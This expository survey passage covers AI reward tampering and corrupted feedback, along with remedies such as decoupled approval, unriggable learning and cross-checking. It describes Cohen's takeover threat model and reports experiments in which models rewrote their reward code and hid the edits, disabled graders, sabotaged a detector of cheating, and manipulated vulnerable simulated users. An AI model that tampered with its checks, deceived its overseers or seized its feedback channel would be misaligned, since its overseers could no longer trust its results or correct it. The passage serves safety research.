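4. **Experiments that separate the explanations are cheap.** A chess program has some twenty moves to choose from and could hardly devise such an experiment. An agent at large in the world could hold up the sheet of paper.
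5. **An achievement that no theoretical argument rules out is probably possible for an agent with enough available actions.** Here the achievement is lasting control over what the camera sees.
6. **A sufficiently advanced agent can beat a weaker one in a contest that it is possible to win.** The contest is over resources, and people are the weaker side.

Suppose the box shows 0.3 and the paper shows 1. The agent receives 1, which refutes the explanation that its reward is the number on the box, so it now has reason to control what the camera sees. Holding up the paper might not be enough, because people would probably notice and switch the agent off, which would end the reward. Cohen adds that a long-term planner would still gain from raising its chance of keeping the maximum reward from 1 − 10⁻⁶ to 1 − 10⁻⁷, so it would always have some use for more defences and more energy, including energy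 that people need to grow food.

The argument applies even when the reward is well written, and no improvement to the box would help. Cohen dislikes the term "specification gaming" because it suggests that designers could avoid the problem by specifying the reward more carefully.

Cohen also extends the argument to learners that infer goals from human behaviour. Such a learner could conclude that people act to bring about good results, or that they act in order to have human-like actions recorded in its machine. If it accepted the second theory, it would take control of the recording equipment. Russell's argument that hijacking the evidence only loses information applies to a robot whose designers have excluded the second theory, so the two disagree largely over whether designers can exclude it.

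In a later essay, *AI X-risk >35% mostly based on a recent peer-reviewed argument*, Cohen concedes that the second assumption can fail, having designed a theoretical agent that violates it, and that the third depends on the agent's surroundings. Cohen still gives only a 10 percent chance that every dangerously advanced agent built by careless developers would violate at least one of the six assumptions, and calls that figure optimistic. This is a personal estimate, and the argument is better evidence about which designs would be dangerous than about how likely anyone is to build them.

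### Whether reward becomes the goal

Cohen's agent tries to maximise its reward. In *Reward is not the optimization target*, Alex Turner (2022) calls an agent a reward optimiser if it reliably prefers getting reward without completing the task to completing the task without getting reward. Turner argues that reinforcement learning does not generally produce such agents, because reward strengthens whatever computations led to it.

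Suppose a person presses a button whenever a robot puts rubbish in a bin. The reward strengthens the robot's computations at that moment, which concern rubbish and bins. Later the robot learns that the button changes its dispositions, and that pressing it would make the robot more inclined to press it again. Nothing in its training has given it a reason to want this, and it even has a reason to leave the button alone, because if it spent its time pressing the button, it would no longer tidy up.

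Turner disputes the common reply that training should produce agents that seek reward because it selects for agents with high reward. Evolution selected for reproductive success, Turner answers, without producing people who care chiefly about it. Also, if a robot earns reward exactly when it reaches a red door, training selects just as strongly for reaching doors and for approaching red things. Turner also rejects arguments from convergence theorems, which guarantee that certain algorithms eventually find the policy with the highest reward. These theorems assume that the agent tries everything, and a robot that did so in the real world would soon destroy itself. In 2023 Turner limited the essay's claims to model-free policy-gradient methods, which adjust a policy directly using the rewards it receives.

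Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, objected in the comments on the essay that a system with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing the actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. He therefore expected training to favour reward-seeking over time, and thought an agent's limited exploration could prevent this only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice. Steve Byrnes replied that reward and task completion might match in an agent's early experience, and that the agent could come to want to complete the task, to get the reward, or both. An agent that mainly wanted to complete the task, and had become intelligent enough to control what it explored, could then avoid experiences that would change its aims.

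Whether an agent learns to prefer reward to its task seems to depend mainly on how often the two differ in training, as Lukas Finnveden pointed out. If they differ only when the agent takes complete control of its reward channel, it may never have the experience that would teach it to prefer reward. But if raters often make small mistakes, the agent gets slightly more reward in many episodes by working out what the rater will reward. The labellers' preference for copied sentences suggests that training on human judgments is more like the second case.

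Cohen replies that an agent in the video games, which has to learn what counts as success in each new game, must treat the score as evidence of success and then do whatever raises the score. Cohen considers this to be trying to maximise reward. Cohen also thinks evolution is a poor comparison because it is slow and can test a disposition only in real bodies. It has had no time to adapt people to sperm banks, whereas a training algorithm with a model of the world could simulate such situations in advance.

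This shows that a capable agent must be able to investigate where reward comes from, but it could do so for the sake of something other than reward. A student who wants to become a doctor may study the marking scheme closely, but she would not accept a perfect mark in exchange for never practising medicine. Turner now considers direct pursuit of reward more likely than he did in 2022, because language models read about rewards and reward-seeking machines before reinforcement learning begins, and training can then strengthen those thoughts. He still predicts that ordinary training will not produce direct pursuit of reward spontaneously.

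Turner's argument succeeds against the view that a reinforcement learner wants reward by definition. It is less reassuring about tampering, because a learner can have reason to tamper without wanting reward. Quintin Pope, whose conversations with Turner prompted the essay, said that the tidying robot would probably want to control the button anyway, to stop people from using it to change the robot's values.

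### What trained models have done

Denison and colleagues (2024), in *Sycophancy to Subterfuge*, tested whether learning small exploits leads a language model to tamper with its own reward. They trained a model on a series of tasks that offered increasingly serious ways to cheat. It could earn reward by echoing a user's political views, then by flattery, and then by altering a checklist to hide unfinished work. Finally, they gave the model access to a copy of the code that calculated its reward, without having trained it to alter such code. The model rewrote its reward in 45 of 32,768 trials, and in 7 of those it also changed the tests that would have exposed the edit. A comparison model trained only to be helpful never rewrote its reward in 100,000 trials.

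A rate of about one in 700 is low, especially since the researchers had set up a path to tampering. But the model is now several generations old, and later models have interfered with their graders in more ordinary settings. In 2025, METR, an organisation that tests AI systems, reported that when OpenAI's o3 model was asked to make a program run faster, it disabled a step that the grader needed to time the program correctly.

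MacDiarmid and colleagues (2025), in *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL*, used coding environments from Anthropic's training. They gave a model documents describing ways to cheat, then trained it on tasks where the cheating worked. One method ended the testing program early with a code that signalled success. Another changed the testing software so that it reported failed tests as passed. Both methods corrupt the test result and leave the assigned program unfinished.

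Once the model had learned these methods, it misbehaved elsewhere. When asked to help build a tool for detecting this kind of cheating, it sabotaged the work in 12 percent of runs. Telling the model during training that the cheating was acceptable largely prevented the other misbehaviour, though the model continued to cheat. Because the model learned the methods from the documents, the experiment is weak evidence about how often models discover them unaided. It is stronger evidence that tampering with one grader can lead a model to undermine other forms of oversight.

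A model can also corrupt its feedback by manipulating the person who gives it. Williams and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, trained language models on approval from simulated users, some of whom gave approval when manipulated. In one therapy conversation, the model encouraged a recovering drug user to take methamphetamine to get through the week. Even when only 2 percent of users were vulnerable, the model learned to recognise and manipulate them while treating the others properly, so a check on a random sample of conversations could easily have missed the manipulation. The simulated users were language models, so the experiment does not show how often real people would reward such advice.

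None of these results settles the dispute between Turner and Cohen, because a model that changes the testing software may be pursuing reward or may have learned to make tests pass by whatever method works. In both cases, the test results are useless to the people who rely on them.

### Judging plans by the present reward function

If the danger comes from an agent's incentives, designers can try to remove them, for example by making sure the agent gains nothing by changing its reward function. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed a version of this in 2007 for programs that could rewrite all their own code. The agent predicts each plan's outcome and scores that outcome with its current reward function, even if the plan would change that function. Everitt and colleagues call this current-reward-function optimisation. *Designing agent incentives to avoid reward tampering*, a plain-language account of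 the proposal by Everitt, Kumar and Hutter, explains that a clear design principle spares designers from guessing which agents are safe.

Let S_t be the state at time t and Θ_t the settings of the reward function at that time. An ordinary agent planning at time k maximises the sum, over future steps t, of

R(S_t; Θ_t)

while an agent that uses its present function maximises the sum of

R(S_t; Θ_k)

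Changing Θ_t at some later time can raise the first sum directly, but not the second.

An agent's future actions will follow whatever reward function it has at the time, so a change to that function could interfere with its current plans. If the agent takes this into account, it has a reason to protect its reward function from everyone, including its designers. If it instead chooses each action as though its current function would guide all its later actions, it has no reason to prevent changes or to seek them.

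The 2019 paper illustrates the difference with a grid in which an agent pushes rocks and diamonds into a goal area. The user wants diamonds and no rocks, but the reward function mistakenly favours rocks. The user corrects the function if the agent passes them. The agent can also step on certain tiles to switch the reward for each type of object between −1 and +1.

| Agent | What it does |
|---|---|
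| Maximises observed reward | Sets both rewards to +1 and collects rocks and diamonds |
| Uses its present function and plans for changes to it | Avoids the user and the tiles, and collects rocks |
| Uses its present function and ignores changes to it | Leaves the tiles alone, does not avoid the user, and collects diamonds |

With one diamond and two rocks in the goal area, the first agent would observe a reward of 3, but the users would value the result at 1 − 2 = −1.

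The guarantee for the third agent requires that the reward function score only the state of the world and have no direct effect on that state. The second condition would fail if, for example, other people could inspect the function, because the agent might then change it to persuade them that it would cooperate. For the agent that plans for changes, the reward function must also carry no information about how the world works. Otherwise, the agent might alter the function to see how the user reacts.

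This remedy removes the agent's incentive to rewrite its reward function, but not its incentive to feed that function false inputs. In the later essay, Cohen objects that an agent with a fixed function from observations to reward would try to control its observations, perhaps by creating other agents to do so. The 2019 paper offers a separate remedy for false inputs, but Cohen argues that it works only if designers give the agent a perfect model of its environment, which nobody can write for the real world.

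Neither version corrects the designers' own mistakes in the reward function. If the current function mistakenly rewards collecting rocks, the agent collects rocks until someone corrects the function. The version that ignores future changes allows this correction, whereas the version that plans for them tries to prevent it. Everitt and colleagues leave designers to choose between the two based on whether accidental changes or lasting errors are the greater danger.

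### Learning that cannot be rigged

An agent that ignores future changes to its reward function cannot prepare for them. Designers may want an agent that expects to learn more about its goal and plans accordingly, without steering what it learns. Armstrong and colleagues define two properties for such a learner.

Let h be a complete history of the agent's actions and observations. After h, a learning process ρ assigns a probability P(R | h, ρ) to each reward function R. The average of the reward functions, weighted by these probabilities, is e_ρ(h), the agent's expected reward function after h.

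A process is **unriggable** if the agent's policy π cannot change this average in expectation. From any point in the history, the sum over complete histories

Σ P(h | π) · e_ρ(h)

must be the same for every policy. The agent may learn things that change its mind, but it cannot push the expected conclusion in a direction it prefers.

A process is **uninfluenceable** if learning about the reward consists entirely of learning facts about the environment. Formally, there must be a rule η that assigns probabilities to reward functions in each possible environment μ, such that

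P(R | h, ρ) = Σ P(R | η, μ) · P(μ | h)

with the sum taken over environments. The agent's history can then reveal which environment it is in, but cannot alter which reward is right there. Every uninfluenceable process is unriggable, though the reverse does not always hold.

The paper's example is a child who will become either a banker or a doctor and adopts whichever career the first parent they ask recommends. The child's life is worth 10 under the banker's reward function and 1 under the doctor's. If the child knows that the mother will say "banker" and the father "doctor", the process is riggable, because the child can choose the answer by choosing which parent to ask. Now suppose that asking the mother subtracts one point, whichever career is right.

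| | Value by the banker's function | Value by the doctor's function | Function the child adopts | Value the child counts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ask the mother | 9 | 0 | Banker's | 9 |
| Ask the father | 10 | 1 | Doctor's | 1 |

Asking the father is better by both reward functions, yet the child asks the mother, because 9 is more than 1. Armstrong and colleagues prove that an optimal agent with an unriggable learning process never makes a choice that is certain to be worse by every reward function, and that any riggable process would lead to such a choice under some relabelling of its reward functions.

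If the child instead knows that the parents agree, but not on which career, asking either parent reveals a fact, and the process is uninfluenceable. In the intermediate case, all four combinations of answers are equally likely. Each parent is as likely to say "banker" as "doctor", so neither choice of parent favours a career in advance, and the process is unriggable. But when the parents disagree, the child's choice of whom to ask still determines which career the child takes to be right. No rule η could describe this, because the same pair of parents would have to make banking right if the child asked the mother and wrong if they asked the father.

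Unriggable learning processes can still lead to very bad behavior. Suppose a coin toss decides whether an agent will play white or black at chess, and the agent's goal is for its own side to win. Before the toss, the agent can choose to reverse this goal, so that it will want its opponent to win. Either way, it is equally likely to end up wanting white or black to win, so the process is unriggable. The agent still reverses the goal, because losing on purpose is easier than winning.

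Armstrong and colleagues offer a general fix based on counterfactuals. An agent told to maximise whatever reward function people write in an envelope an hour from now can write one there itself. If the instruction refers instead to what people would have written if they had never switched the agent on, the agent gains nothing by writing in the envelope. The same approach works for any learning process if the designers choose a default policy and define the correct reward function as the one the agent would have learned by following that policy.

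The test environment was a small grid with money for a banker in one direction and a stethoscope for a doctor in the other. The money was worth 10 under the banker reward function, the stethoscope was worth 1 under the doctor reward function, and each step reduced the reward by 0.1. The counterfactual agent's default policy was to ask the mother, so what she would say determined its correct reward.

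When both parents were certain to say "doctor", the standard agent avoided asking. Until it asked, it gave each career a probability of one half, so it went straight to the money and calculated its reward as ½ × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9, but its reward under the correct function was −0.1. The counterfactual agent already knew what the mother would say, so it went straight to the stethoscope and received 0.9. When all four combinations of answers were equally likely, the standard agent asked the father because he was closer. It expected 5.2, but its average reward by the mother's standard was 2.45, compared with 5.0 for the counterfactual agent.

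An uninfluenceable learner has no incentive to steer the learning process towards a goal that is easier to satisfy. It may still have an incentive to learn faster, and Everitt and colleagues warn that it might forcefully interrogate people about their preferences. A learner that infers the reward directly could also dismiss a valid correction if its likelihood model wrongly treats it as uninformative. The counterfactual version doesn't need that likelihood model, but it must predict what people would have said in circumstances that didn't occur.

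Neither property ensures that the source of the feedback is right. The grid experiment defines the mother's answer as correct, but if she had misjudged her child, the counterfactual agent would have pursued the wrong goal more efficiently than the standard agent. People could fix such mistakes if they could revise the learning process later, but Armstrong and colleagues acknowledge that a process people can modify while it runs is almost certainly riggable. Their remedy therefore requires designers to settle many questions in advance, including what counts as "asking" and who counts as a "parent", which makes early errors harder to correct.

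### Asking about an action the agent does not take

Another remedy changes the training signal. *Avoiding Tampering Incentives in Deep RL via Decoupled Approval* (Uesato et al., 2020) trains agents on approval, a judge's rating of how good an action is. The agent maximises only its immediate approval and leaves the judge to consider long-term consequences. This removes the incentive for long schemes, but an action that corrupts its own rating can still earn high approval immediately.

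Decoupling separates the action the agent performs from the action the judge rates. In each situation, the agent draws two actions independently from its policy, performs one, and asks the judge to rate the other. The rating changes only the probability of the rated action.

Suppose an agent can work, which the judge rates 0.8, or tamper, which the judge rates 0 but which makes every rating arrive as 1. With ordinary approval, working earns 0.8 and tampering earns 1, so training favours tampering. Now suppose the agent draws the action it takes and the action it asks about separately, with a 10 percent chance of tampering in each draw. When it asks about working, the rating is 0.8 if it works and 1 if it tampers, which averages 0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.82. When it asks about tampering, the average is 0.9 × 0 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. Tampering raises both averages, but working still has a much higher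 one, so training reduces the probability of tampering.

The general argument is short when corruption adds an amount to the rating. Let a be the action the agent performs, q the action it asks about, A(q) the judge's real approval and c(a) the corruption. A policy-gradient method changes the policy in proportion to

[A(q) + c(a)] · ∇ log π(q)

where ∇ log π(q) is the direction of change that makes action q more likely. Because the agent draws a and q independently, the expected contribution of the corruption is E[c(a)] · E[∇ log π(q)]. The second factor is zero, since the probabilities of all actions must still add up to 1 after any change. Corruption then makes training noisier without pushing it in any particular direction.

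The result depends on the corruption affecting ratings in the same way whatever the question is. Suppose tampering instead replaced the judge's rating with 1 for questions about tampering and 0 for questions about working. The averages in the example would then be 0.1 for tampering and 0.72 for working, so training would still discourage tampering at first. But if the agent tampered more than about 44 percent of the time, tampering would have the higher average rating and would reinforce itself. Manipulating a person could corrupt ratings in either way. A message that puts a judge in a generous mood raises all ratings alike, whereas one that persuades the judge that flattery is good for people raises the ratings for flattery in particular.

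Uesato and colleagues tested the method on REALab, a DeepMind platform that stores feedback in the positions of blocks in a simulated three-dimensional world. An agent can change its feedback by pushing the blocks. The standard reinforcement learner learned to tamper with its feedback, while the decoupled agents learned their tasks without tampering.

To separate the effect of decoupling from that of a short horizon, the researchers also gave one pair of agents approval for the action they were performing. For another agent, they trained a neural network to recognise tampering from labelled examples and subtracted a penalty from the true reward whenever the network detected it. Such a detector is itself part of the feedback channel, and a learner trained to avoid the penalty may find kinds of tampering that the examples did not include.

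The approval in these experiments came from a program. The researchers first trained an agent whose feedback was secure from tampering, then used its estimates of each action's value to rate the other agents' actions. In a real deployment, people would have to supply these ratings, and Cohen argues that people cannot predict the long-term value of an advanced agent's most inventive plans. In Cohen's view, an agent trained this way takes whichever action a person would consider most promising, so it is no more capable and no safer than one that imitates a thoughtful person.

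Decoupling also doesn't correct the judge's honest mistakes, because it leaves the judge's real approval A(q) unchanged. The labellers who preferred copied sentences would have preferred them whichever summary the model had actually produced. Everitt and colleagues had earlier used decoupled feedback for a different purpose, to make the true reward learnable by comparing several reports about the same state.

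## Cross-checking feedback across situations

A learner can compare reports about a state only if it receives more than one. In ordinary reinforcement learning, every state is what Everitt and colleagues call self-observing, meaning that the learner observes a state's reward only while in that state. The house robot therefore gets no other report on the shower's reward, however often it tests its sensor in other rooms.

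### Reports from elsewhere

Feedback is decoupled when the learner can receive it about one state while in another. (Decoupled approval makes a similar separation between actions, to stop tampering from reinforcing itself.) Everitt and colleagues write this as a small change to the CRMDP. In place of the corruption function C, the model has a separate observed reward function for each state the learner might be in:

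⟨S, A, R, T, Ṙ, {R̂_s}⟩

In state s, the learner receives a pair ⟨s′, R̂_s(s′)⟩, where s′ is a state drawn at random and R̂_s(s′) is the reward reported for it. If no report about s′ is available from s, R̂_s(s′) is blank, written #. Corruption is a mismatch between R̂_s(s′) and the true reward Ṙ(s′). An ordinary CRMDP is the special case in which R̂_s(s′) is blank whenever s and s′ differ.

An observation graph has a point for each state and an arrow from s to s′ if a learner in s can receive a report about s′. In ordinary reinforcement learning, each point has only one arrow, which loops back to it. With decoupled feedback, arrows also run between points, so the shower might have arrows from the kitchen, the hall and the garage. The robot can then ask someone in the kitchen, while its sensor is dry, whether it should be standing in the shower.

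### Two states and one possible error

The paper's smallest example has two states, s₁ and s₂, each with a reward of 0 or 1. The learner knows that at most one state is corrupt, but not which. An ordinary learner observes a reward of 0 in s₁ and 1 in s₂. A decoupled learner receives reports about both states while in each state, and both sets of reports give 0 for s₁ and 1 for s₂.

| True rewards of s₁ and s₂ | What must be corrupt, for the ordinary learner | What must be corrupt, for the decoupled learner |
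|---|---|---|
| 0 and 1 | Nothing | Nothing |
| 0 and 0 | s₂ | Both states |
| 1 and 1 | s₁ | Both states |
| 1 and 0 | Both states | Both states |

Since at most one state is corrupt, the ordinary learner can rule out only the last row, which leaves three possible true rewards. The decoupled learner can rule out every row but the first.

The decoupled learner succeeds because a fault in s₂ can falsify any report the learner receives there but none that it receives in s₁, not merely because it has more data.

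### How many reports are enough

Theorem 19 of the paper generalises the example. As before, designers may know that certain states are safe, and at most q of the others are corrupt. "Corrupt" now describes the place where the learner receives a report, whichever state the report is about. Suppose the learner can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time. It can then learn the whole true reward function, in a finite expected number of steps, if every state s′ meets at least one of two conditions:

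- the learner can observe the reward of s′ from a safe state, or
- it can observe the reward of s′ from more than 2q states.

A report from a safe state is accurate by assumption, so one is enough. Without one, the learner takes a majority vote. Suppose q = 2, the true reward of the shower is 0, and the robot can hear about the shower in five places.

| Where the robot is | Corrupt? | Reported reward of the shower |
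|---|---|---|
| Kitchen | No | 0 |
| Hall | No | 0 |
| Study | No | 0 |
| Garage | Yes | 1 |
| Shower | Yes | 1 |

The accurate reports always agree with one another, and there are at least three of them, so they outnumber the false ones even when the false ones also agree. With only four places, the vote could tie two to two, which is why the theorem requires more than 2q.

Everitt and colleagues add that slightly weaker conditions would be enough if the learner identified corrupt states as it went and excluded them. In this example, the vote on the shower also shows that the garage and the shower are corrupt. Since at most two states are corrupt, the robot can trust every report it hears in the other three rooms, even one about a fourth thing that it can hear about in only one of them.

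The guarantee says little about speed. The proof uses a learner that wanders at random until it has received every available report in every state, and bounds its expected time by

4D · |A|^(2D) · |S|³

where D is the expected travel time between the two states that are hardest to get between. For ten rooms, two actions and D = 5, the bound is about 20 million steps. A robot with a map would need far fewer.

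Once the true reward is learnable, the CR agent, which maximises expected true reward, escapes the heavy losses of Theorem 16. Theorem 20 says that under the conditions of Theorem 19,

lim (t → ∞) Reg(M, π, s₀, t) / t = 0

so its total regret grows more slowly than time, and its average loss per step shrinks towards zero. The proof compares the agent with a cruder policy that explores until it knows the true reward and then runs UCRL2, a standard algorithm for ordinary MDPs. The exploration costs a bounded amount, and after it the regret of UCRL2 grows roughly with the square root of time. The CR agent minimises regret averaged over its prior. If it kept losing a fixed amount per step in some world that its prior allows, its average regret would eventually exceed that of the cruder policy, which is impossible.

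### Four sources of feedback

Everitt and colleagues apply the condition to four ways of telling a learner what people want.

| Source of feedback | Where the learner hears about a given state | Does the condition hold? |
|---|---|---|
| Reward signal | In that state only | Only if nothing is corrupt |
| Watching a person act | In states a few steps away from it | Often not |
| Stories | Almost anywhere | Plausibly, by majority vote |
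| Occasional careful evaluation by a person | In a safe place, such as the laboratory | Plausibly, through the safe state |

With an ordinary reward signal, each state has one observer, itself, and one is more than 2q only if q is zero.

A person's actions give information about the places they lead to. If someone in the hall turns towards the kitchen rather than the garage, a learner can infer that the kitchen is worth at least as much to them as the garage. But the learner finds out little about distant places, so each state may have few observers. In the example of the robot that misread a person's attempts to leave s₂, all the evidence about both states came from s₂.

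Mark Riedl and Brent Harrison suggested that a learner could get its values from stories, because news reports, novels and fairy tales convey what a culture approves of. A story can describe a state the learner has never visited, and the learner can hear it wherever its story channel works. Everitt and colleagues imagine a learner that finds a spot where every story it receives is about its own greatness. That spot is one corrupt observer, and the stories heard in other places would outweigh it.

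The last method is a version of semi-supervised reinforcement learning, in which a person occasionally gives a considered judgement of a situation. If the person gives it in a laboratory that the designers have secured, one judgement is enough to establish the reward of each situation it covers.

This ranking depends on the kind of error. Everitt and colleagues designed the assumption for faults in the learner's senses, which vary with where the learner is, and they say that irrational behaviour and mistaken evaluations probably need different assumptions. A robot that consults the same library of stories in twenty rooms has twenty chances to catch a garbled transmission, but it can't catch a prejudice in the library this way because the prejudice is the same in every room.

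The paper recommends combining sources. People learn values from pleasure and pain, from watching others, from stories and from their parents' judgements, and a learner that did the same would meet the condition most easily. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (2022) proves a related result about sources that are ambiguous rather than false. If each of two sources rules out some reward functions that the other leaves open, together they leave fewer possibilities than either does alone. The 2022 paper adds, however, that most kinds of data from a single environment seem to be ambiguous in similar ways, and it suggests collecting data from several environments.

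A conflict between two sources is harder to resolve because there is no majority. The usual Bayesian method multiplies their likelihoods, which is right only if the learner models each source correctly. Krasheninnikov, Shah and van Hoof (2021), in *Combining reward information from multiple sources*, propose that the learner should consider a broader range of possible reward functions when two sources conflict. This protects it if one source is wrong, but uses less of the information in the one that is right.

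### Errors with a common cause

Theorem 19 doesn't require observers to be independent. The garage and the shower could be corrupt for the same reason and the majority vote would still be right. The theorem does require a correct limit, q, on how many observers are wrong at once, and a common cause can push the number of wrong observers past that limit. If the skimming rater, who always picks the longer answer, judges the same pair of answers for the robot in five different rooms, all five reports favour the longer one. Five raters who skim because they all have the same quota would produce the same result. The theorem also requires more than 2q observers, which is impossible when every observer is wrong, because q then equals the number of observers. Hiring more raters from the same pool doesn't help, because it raises q along with the number of observers.

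*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives the clearest analysis of a bias that raters share. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the standard way of training language models on people's comparisons, and sycophancy is a model's tendency to agree with a user who is wrong. The analysis assumes unlimited comparisons, so no random error remains. If raters on balance favour answers that endorse the user's mistake, the reward model still reproduces that preference.

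Shapira and colleagues also tested public reward models on questions where a user had suggested a wrong answer or challenged the model's reply. For each prompt, they generated 64 responses that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected the mistake. On roughly 30 to 40 percent of prompts, the agreeing responses had the higher average reward. This does not establish that raters caused the bias, since a reward model can also develop biases of its own. They conjecture that the bias would shrink if the person who wrote a prompt never rated the answers to it, because someone who holds a misconception tends to like answers that repeat it. Separate raters would help less if people simply find agreement more pleasant to read.

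Working conditions might be another common cause. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk, 2026) suggests that long exposure to distressing material could shift the preferences of everyone doing the same job in the same direction. Checks for disagreement between raters would then miss the shift. The paper presents this as a hypothesis to test and contains no new data.

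There are measurements for automated judges. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, gave nine language models from seven families 1,000 pairs of sentences and asked how the second related to the first: whether it followed, contradicted it or did neither. The majority answer of 100 people counted as correct. If the errors of k judges have an average correlation φ̄, the panel is worth about

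k / (1 + (k − 1) · φ̄)

independent votes. Kohli found φ̄ = 0.391, which makes nine judges worth 9 / 4.13, or about 2.2. However many such judges one added, the figure could never pass 1/0.391, or about 2.6.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. On the 319 items where the panel was unanimous, it was wrong 9.1 percent of the time, and a learner that took unanimity as proof would have been certain of those wrong answers. Choosing judges from different companies did not solve the problem, since the three pairs with the most similar errors each came from two different companies. Asking the models to reason before answering made their errors slightly more alike.

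The nine judges were again worth only about two votes on a set of comparisons with fixed correct answers, where the result doesn't depend on the majority of 100 people, a standard that may be questionable when a sentence is ambiguous. The judges were models from 2024 and 2025, so the exact figure may have changed. Kohli estimates that ten human annotators are worth between four and six independent votes, so people's errors overlap too, though apparently less than the models' errors do.

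### When the other assumptions fail

Without any limit on corruption, the no-free-lunch argument applies to decoupled feedback too. But a limit that is slightly too low can be worse than none, because the learner trusts it. If designers assume q = 1 and provide three observers, two false reports that agree will outvote the third, and the learner will treat the result as proved. Wrongly assuming that a state is safe is even more serious, because the learner treats a single report from a safe state as conclusive. If the laboratory is assumed safe but has a fault, the learner will accept any false report it receives there.

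The theorem also assumes that the learner knows where it is. If its location sensor fails, it may record reports from the garage as coming from the kitchen and count one corrupt observer twice. Everitt and colleagues leave this as an open question. *Robust Asynchronous Q-Learning under Reward and State Corruption via Batching* allows false readings of the next state, but it assumes that each reading goes wrong at random with a fixed probability, so it does not cover a location sensor that always fails in the same room.

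The model also doesn't let the learner change which states are corrupt. A learner that built a box around its own sensors and controlled what they received would get corrupt feedback in every room, including the laboratory. Cross-checking can therefore expose tampering that affects a few places, but it can't protect against a learner that can tamper with all its sources at once. The proofs also assume that there are few enough states for the learner to visit them all. In a larger world, the learner has to guess the reward of one state from what it knows about others.

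### Checking a state against its neighbours

That kind of guess can itself serve as a check. Mancuso, Kisielewski and colleagues (2019), in *Detecting Spiky Corruption in Markov Decision Processes*, showed that a learner can sometimes find corrupt states without any decoupled feedback. They assume that similar states have similar true rewards, and that corruption shows up as a spike. The designers supply a distance d between states, and the true reward must satisfy

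|Ṙ(x) − Ṙ(y)| ≤ d(x, y)

for every pair of states x and y. Two observed rewards conflict if they differ by more than this distance allows. There must be at least one accurate state, and every corrupt state must conflict with the accurate ones more than any accurate state conflicts with all the others.

The learner ranks the states by how badly they conflict with the rest, then works down the list, marking each one as corrupt and setting it aside. It stops when the next state conflicts with none of the remaining states. Mancuso and colleagues prove that this method finds all the corrupt states and no others.

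The test grid had 25 squares. The goal in one corner was worth 10, and the reward fell gradually to 6 along the two far edges. Two other corners were worth 6 but showed 11. Two readings conflicted if they differed by more than the number of moves between their squares, so a corner showing 11 conflicted with an adjacent square showing 7. Each false corner conflicted with at least seven accurate squares, while an accurate square could conflict only with the two false corners. After identifying the false corners, the learner replaced each of their readings with the lowest value that the accurate squares allowed. For the corner beside the 7, that was 7 − 1 = 6, which happens to be its true reward.

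A standard learner headed for a corner with a falsely high reward, averaging an observed total of 73 but a true total of 48. The learner with the check reached a true total of 64, the same as a learner given the true rewards, but needed 1.8 times as many episodes. It also succeeded on a second grid where corrupt squares lay across the best route, although the theory guarantees optimal behaviour only if some best route avoids every corrupt state.

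The method depends on somebody choosing the right distance before learning starts. Many real rewards change sharply between similar situations. Crossing a finishing line earns a large reward and stopping a metre short earns nothing, so the method could mark the true reward for finishing as corrupt. Allowing larger jumps would prevent this mistake but also let through false rewards that differ from their neighbours by the same amount. The method also cannot detect smooth corruption. If a bug flips the sign of every reward, as one did in the 2019 work on human preferences, the reversed rewards are exactly as smooth as the true ones, and the learner finds no conflicts. Mancuso and colleagues acknowledge that they needed "quite a few assumptions" and suggest that future work learn the distance from data.

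### One verified record

All these results assume that a learner draws the right conclusion from a good check. Nik Khah tested whether language models do, using the game in which swapped buttons and a lying scorekeeper produce identical reports. After round four, the buttons may or may not have swapped, and the scorekeeper may or may not have started lying, which gives four situations that form two pairs. Within each pair, the text of the game is identical, and only the verified record, the independent statement of one round's reward, differs.

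Nik Khah built 64 versions of the game, called worlds, with different button names and hidden settings. Each was written in four styles, ranging from a terse log to sports commentary. Some prompts left out the record and others included the answer, to separate failures to read the game from failures to reason about it. Including a second question about which of two new buttons gave a reward, there were 10,240 prompts per model. The table shows the percentage of correct verdicts on the scorekeeper when the prompt included the record.

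| Situation | Qwen2.5, 32 billion parameters | Qwen2.5, 72 billion | Llama 3.1, 70 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest, buttons unchanged | 84 | 62 | 74 |
| Honest, buttons swapped | 76 | 42 | 52 |
| Lying, buttons unchanged | 93 | 100 | 99.6 |
| Lying, buttons swapped | 94 | 100 | 99.6 |

All three models were worse at clearing honest scorekeepers when the buttons had swapped. In that case, the 72-billion-parameter model's false accusation rate rose from 38 to 58 percent. Nik Khah had predicted 35 percent before the run.

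Without the record, the 72-billion-parameter model blamed the scorekeeper whenever the reports flipped. With the record, its verdicts matched this rule only 55 percent of the time, so it was using the record, though unevenly. Details unrelated to honesty also affected the results. For the Qwen models, accuracy on honest scorekeepers fell by 24 to 35 percentage points when the record concerned round six instead of round five. Llama's verdicts depended more on which letter stood for "honest". When the prompt only stated the answer, Llama accused an honest scorekeeper 4 percent of the time, but adding a record that agreed with the answer raised this to 29 percent.

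Some of these figures are weaker than others. Nik Khah had decided in advance that a model scoring below 90 percent with the answer printed could not read the task. A smaller Llama model scored 62 percent and was excluded. The three large models pass on their overall averages, but if the rule applies to each situation separately, the 72-billion-parameter model and the larger Llama both fail where the buttons had swapped, with 89 and 74 percent. Another registered rule disqualifies the larger Llama's result for unchanged buttons, because the model did better with the record alone than with the record and the answer together. The 38 percent result holds under either reading of the 90 percent rule, since the same model scored 100 percent on those games when the answer was printed. Both results for the smaller Qwen model also hold.

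These older models had to answer without written reasoning, but newer models that do reason in writing can make the opposite mistake. In *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?* (2026), Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues gave small models from the Qwen 3.5 and Gemma 4 families multiple-choice questions with a hint from a source of stated accuracy. A hint from a source that is never right should rule out the answer it suggests, but it made both models more likely to choose that answer. Models also differ in how much they adjust to a source's stated accuracy. In *When Models Defer to Wrong Answers* (2026), a Gemma model followed 1.3 percent of wrong hints when the prompt called the source 20 percent reliable and 58.6 percent when it called the source 90 percent reliable. Qwen3-32B followed wrong hints at similar rates in both cases.

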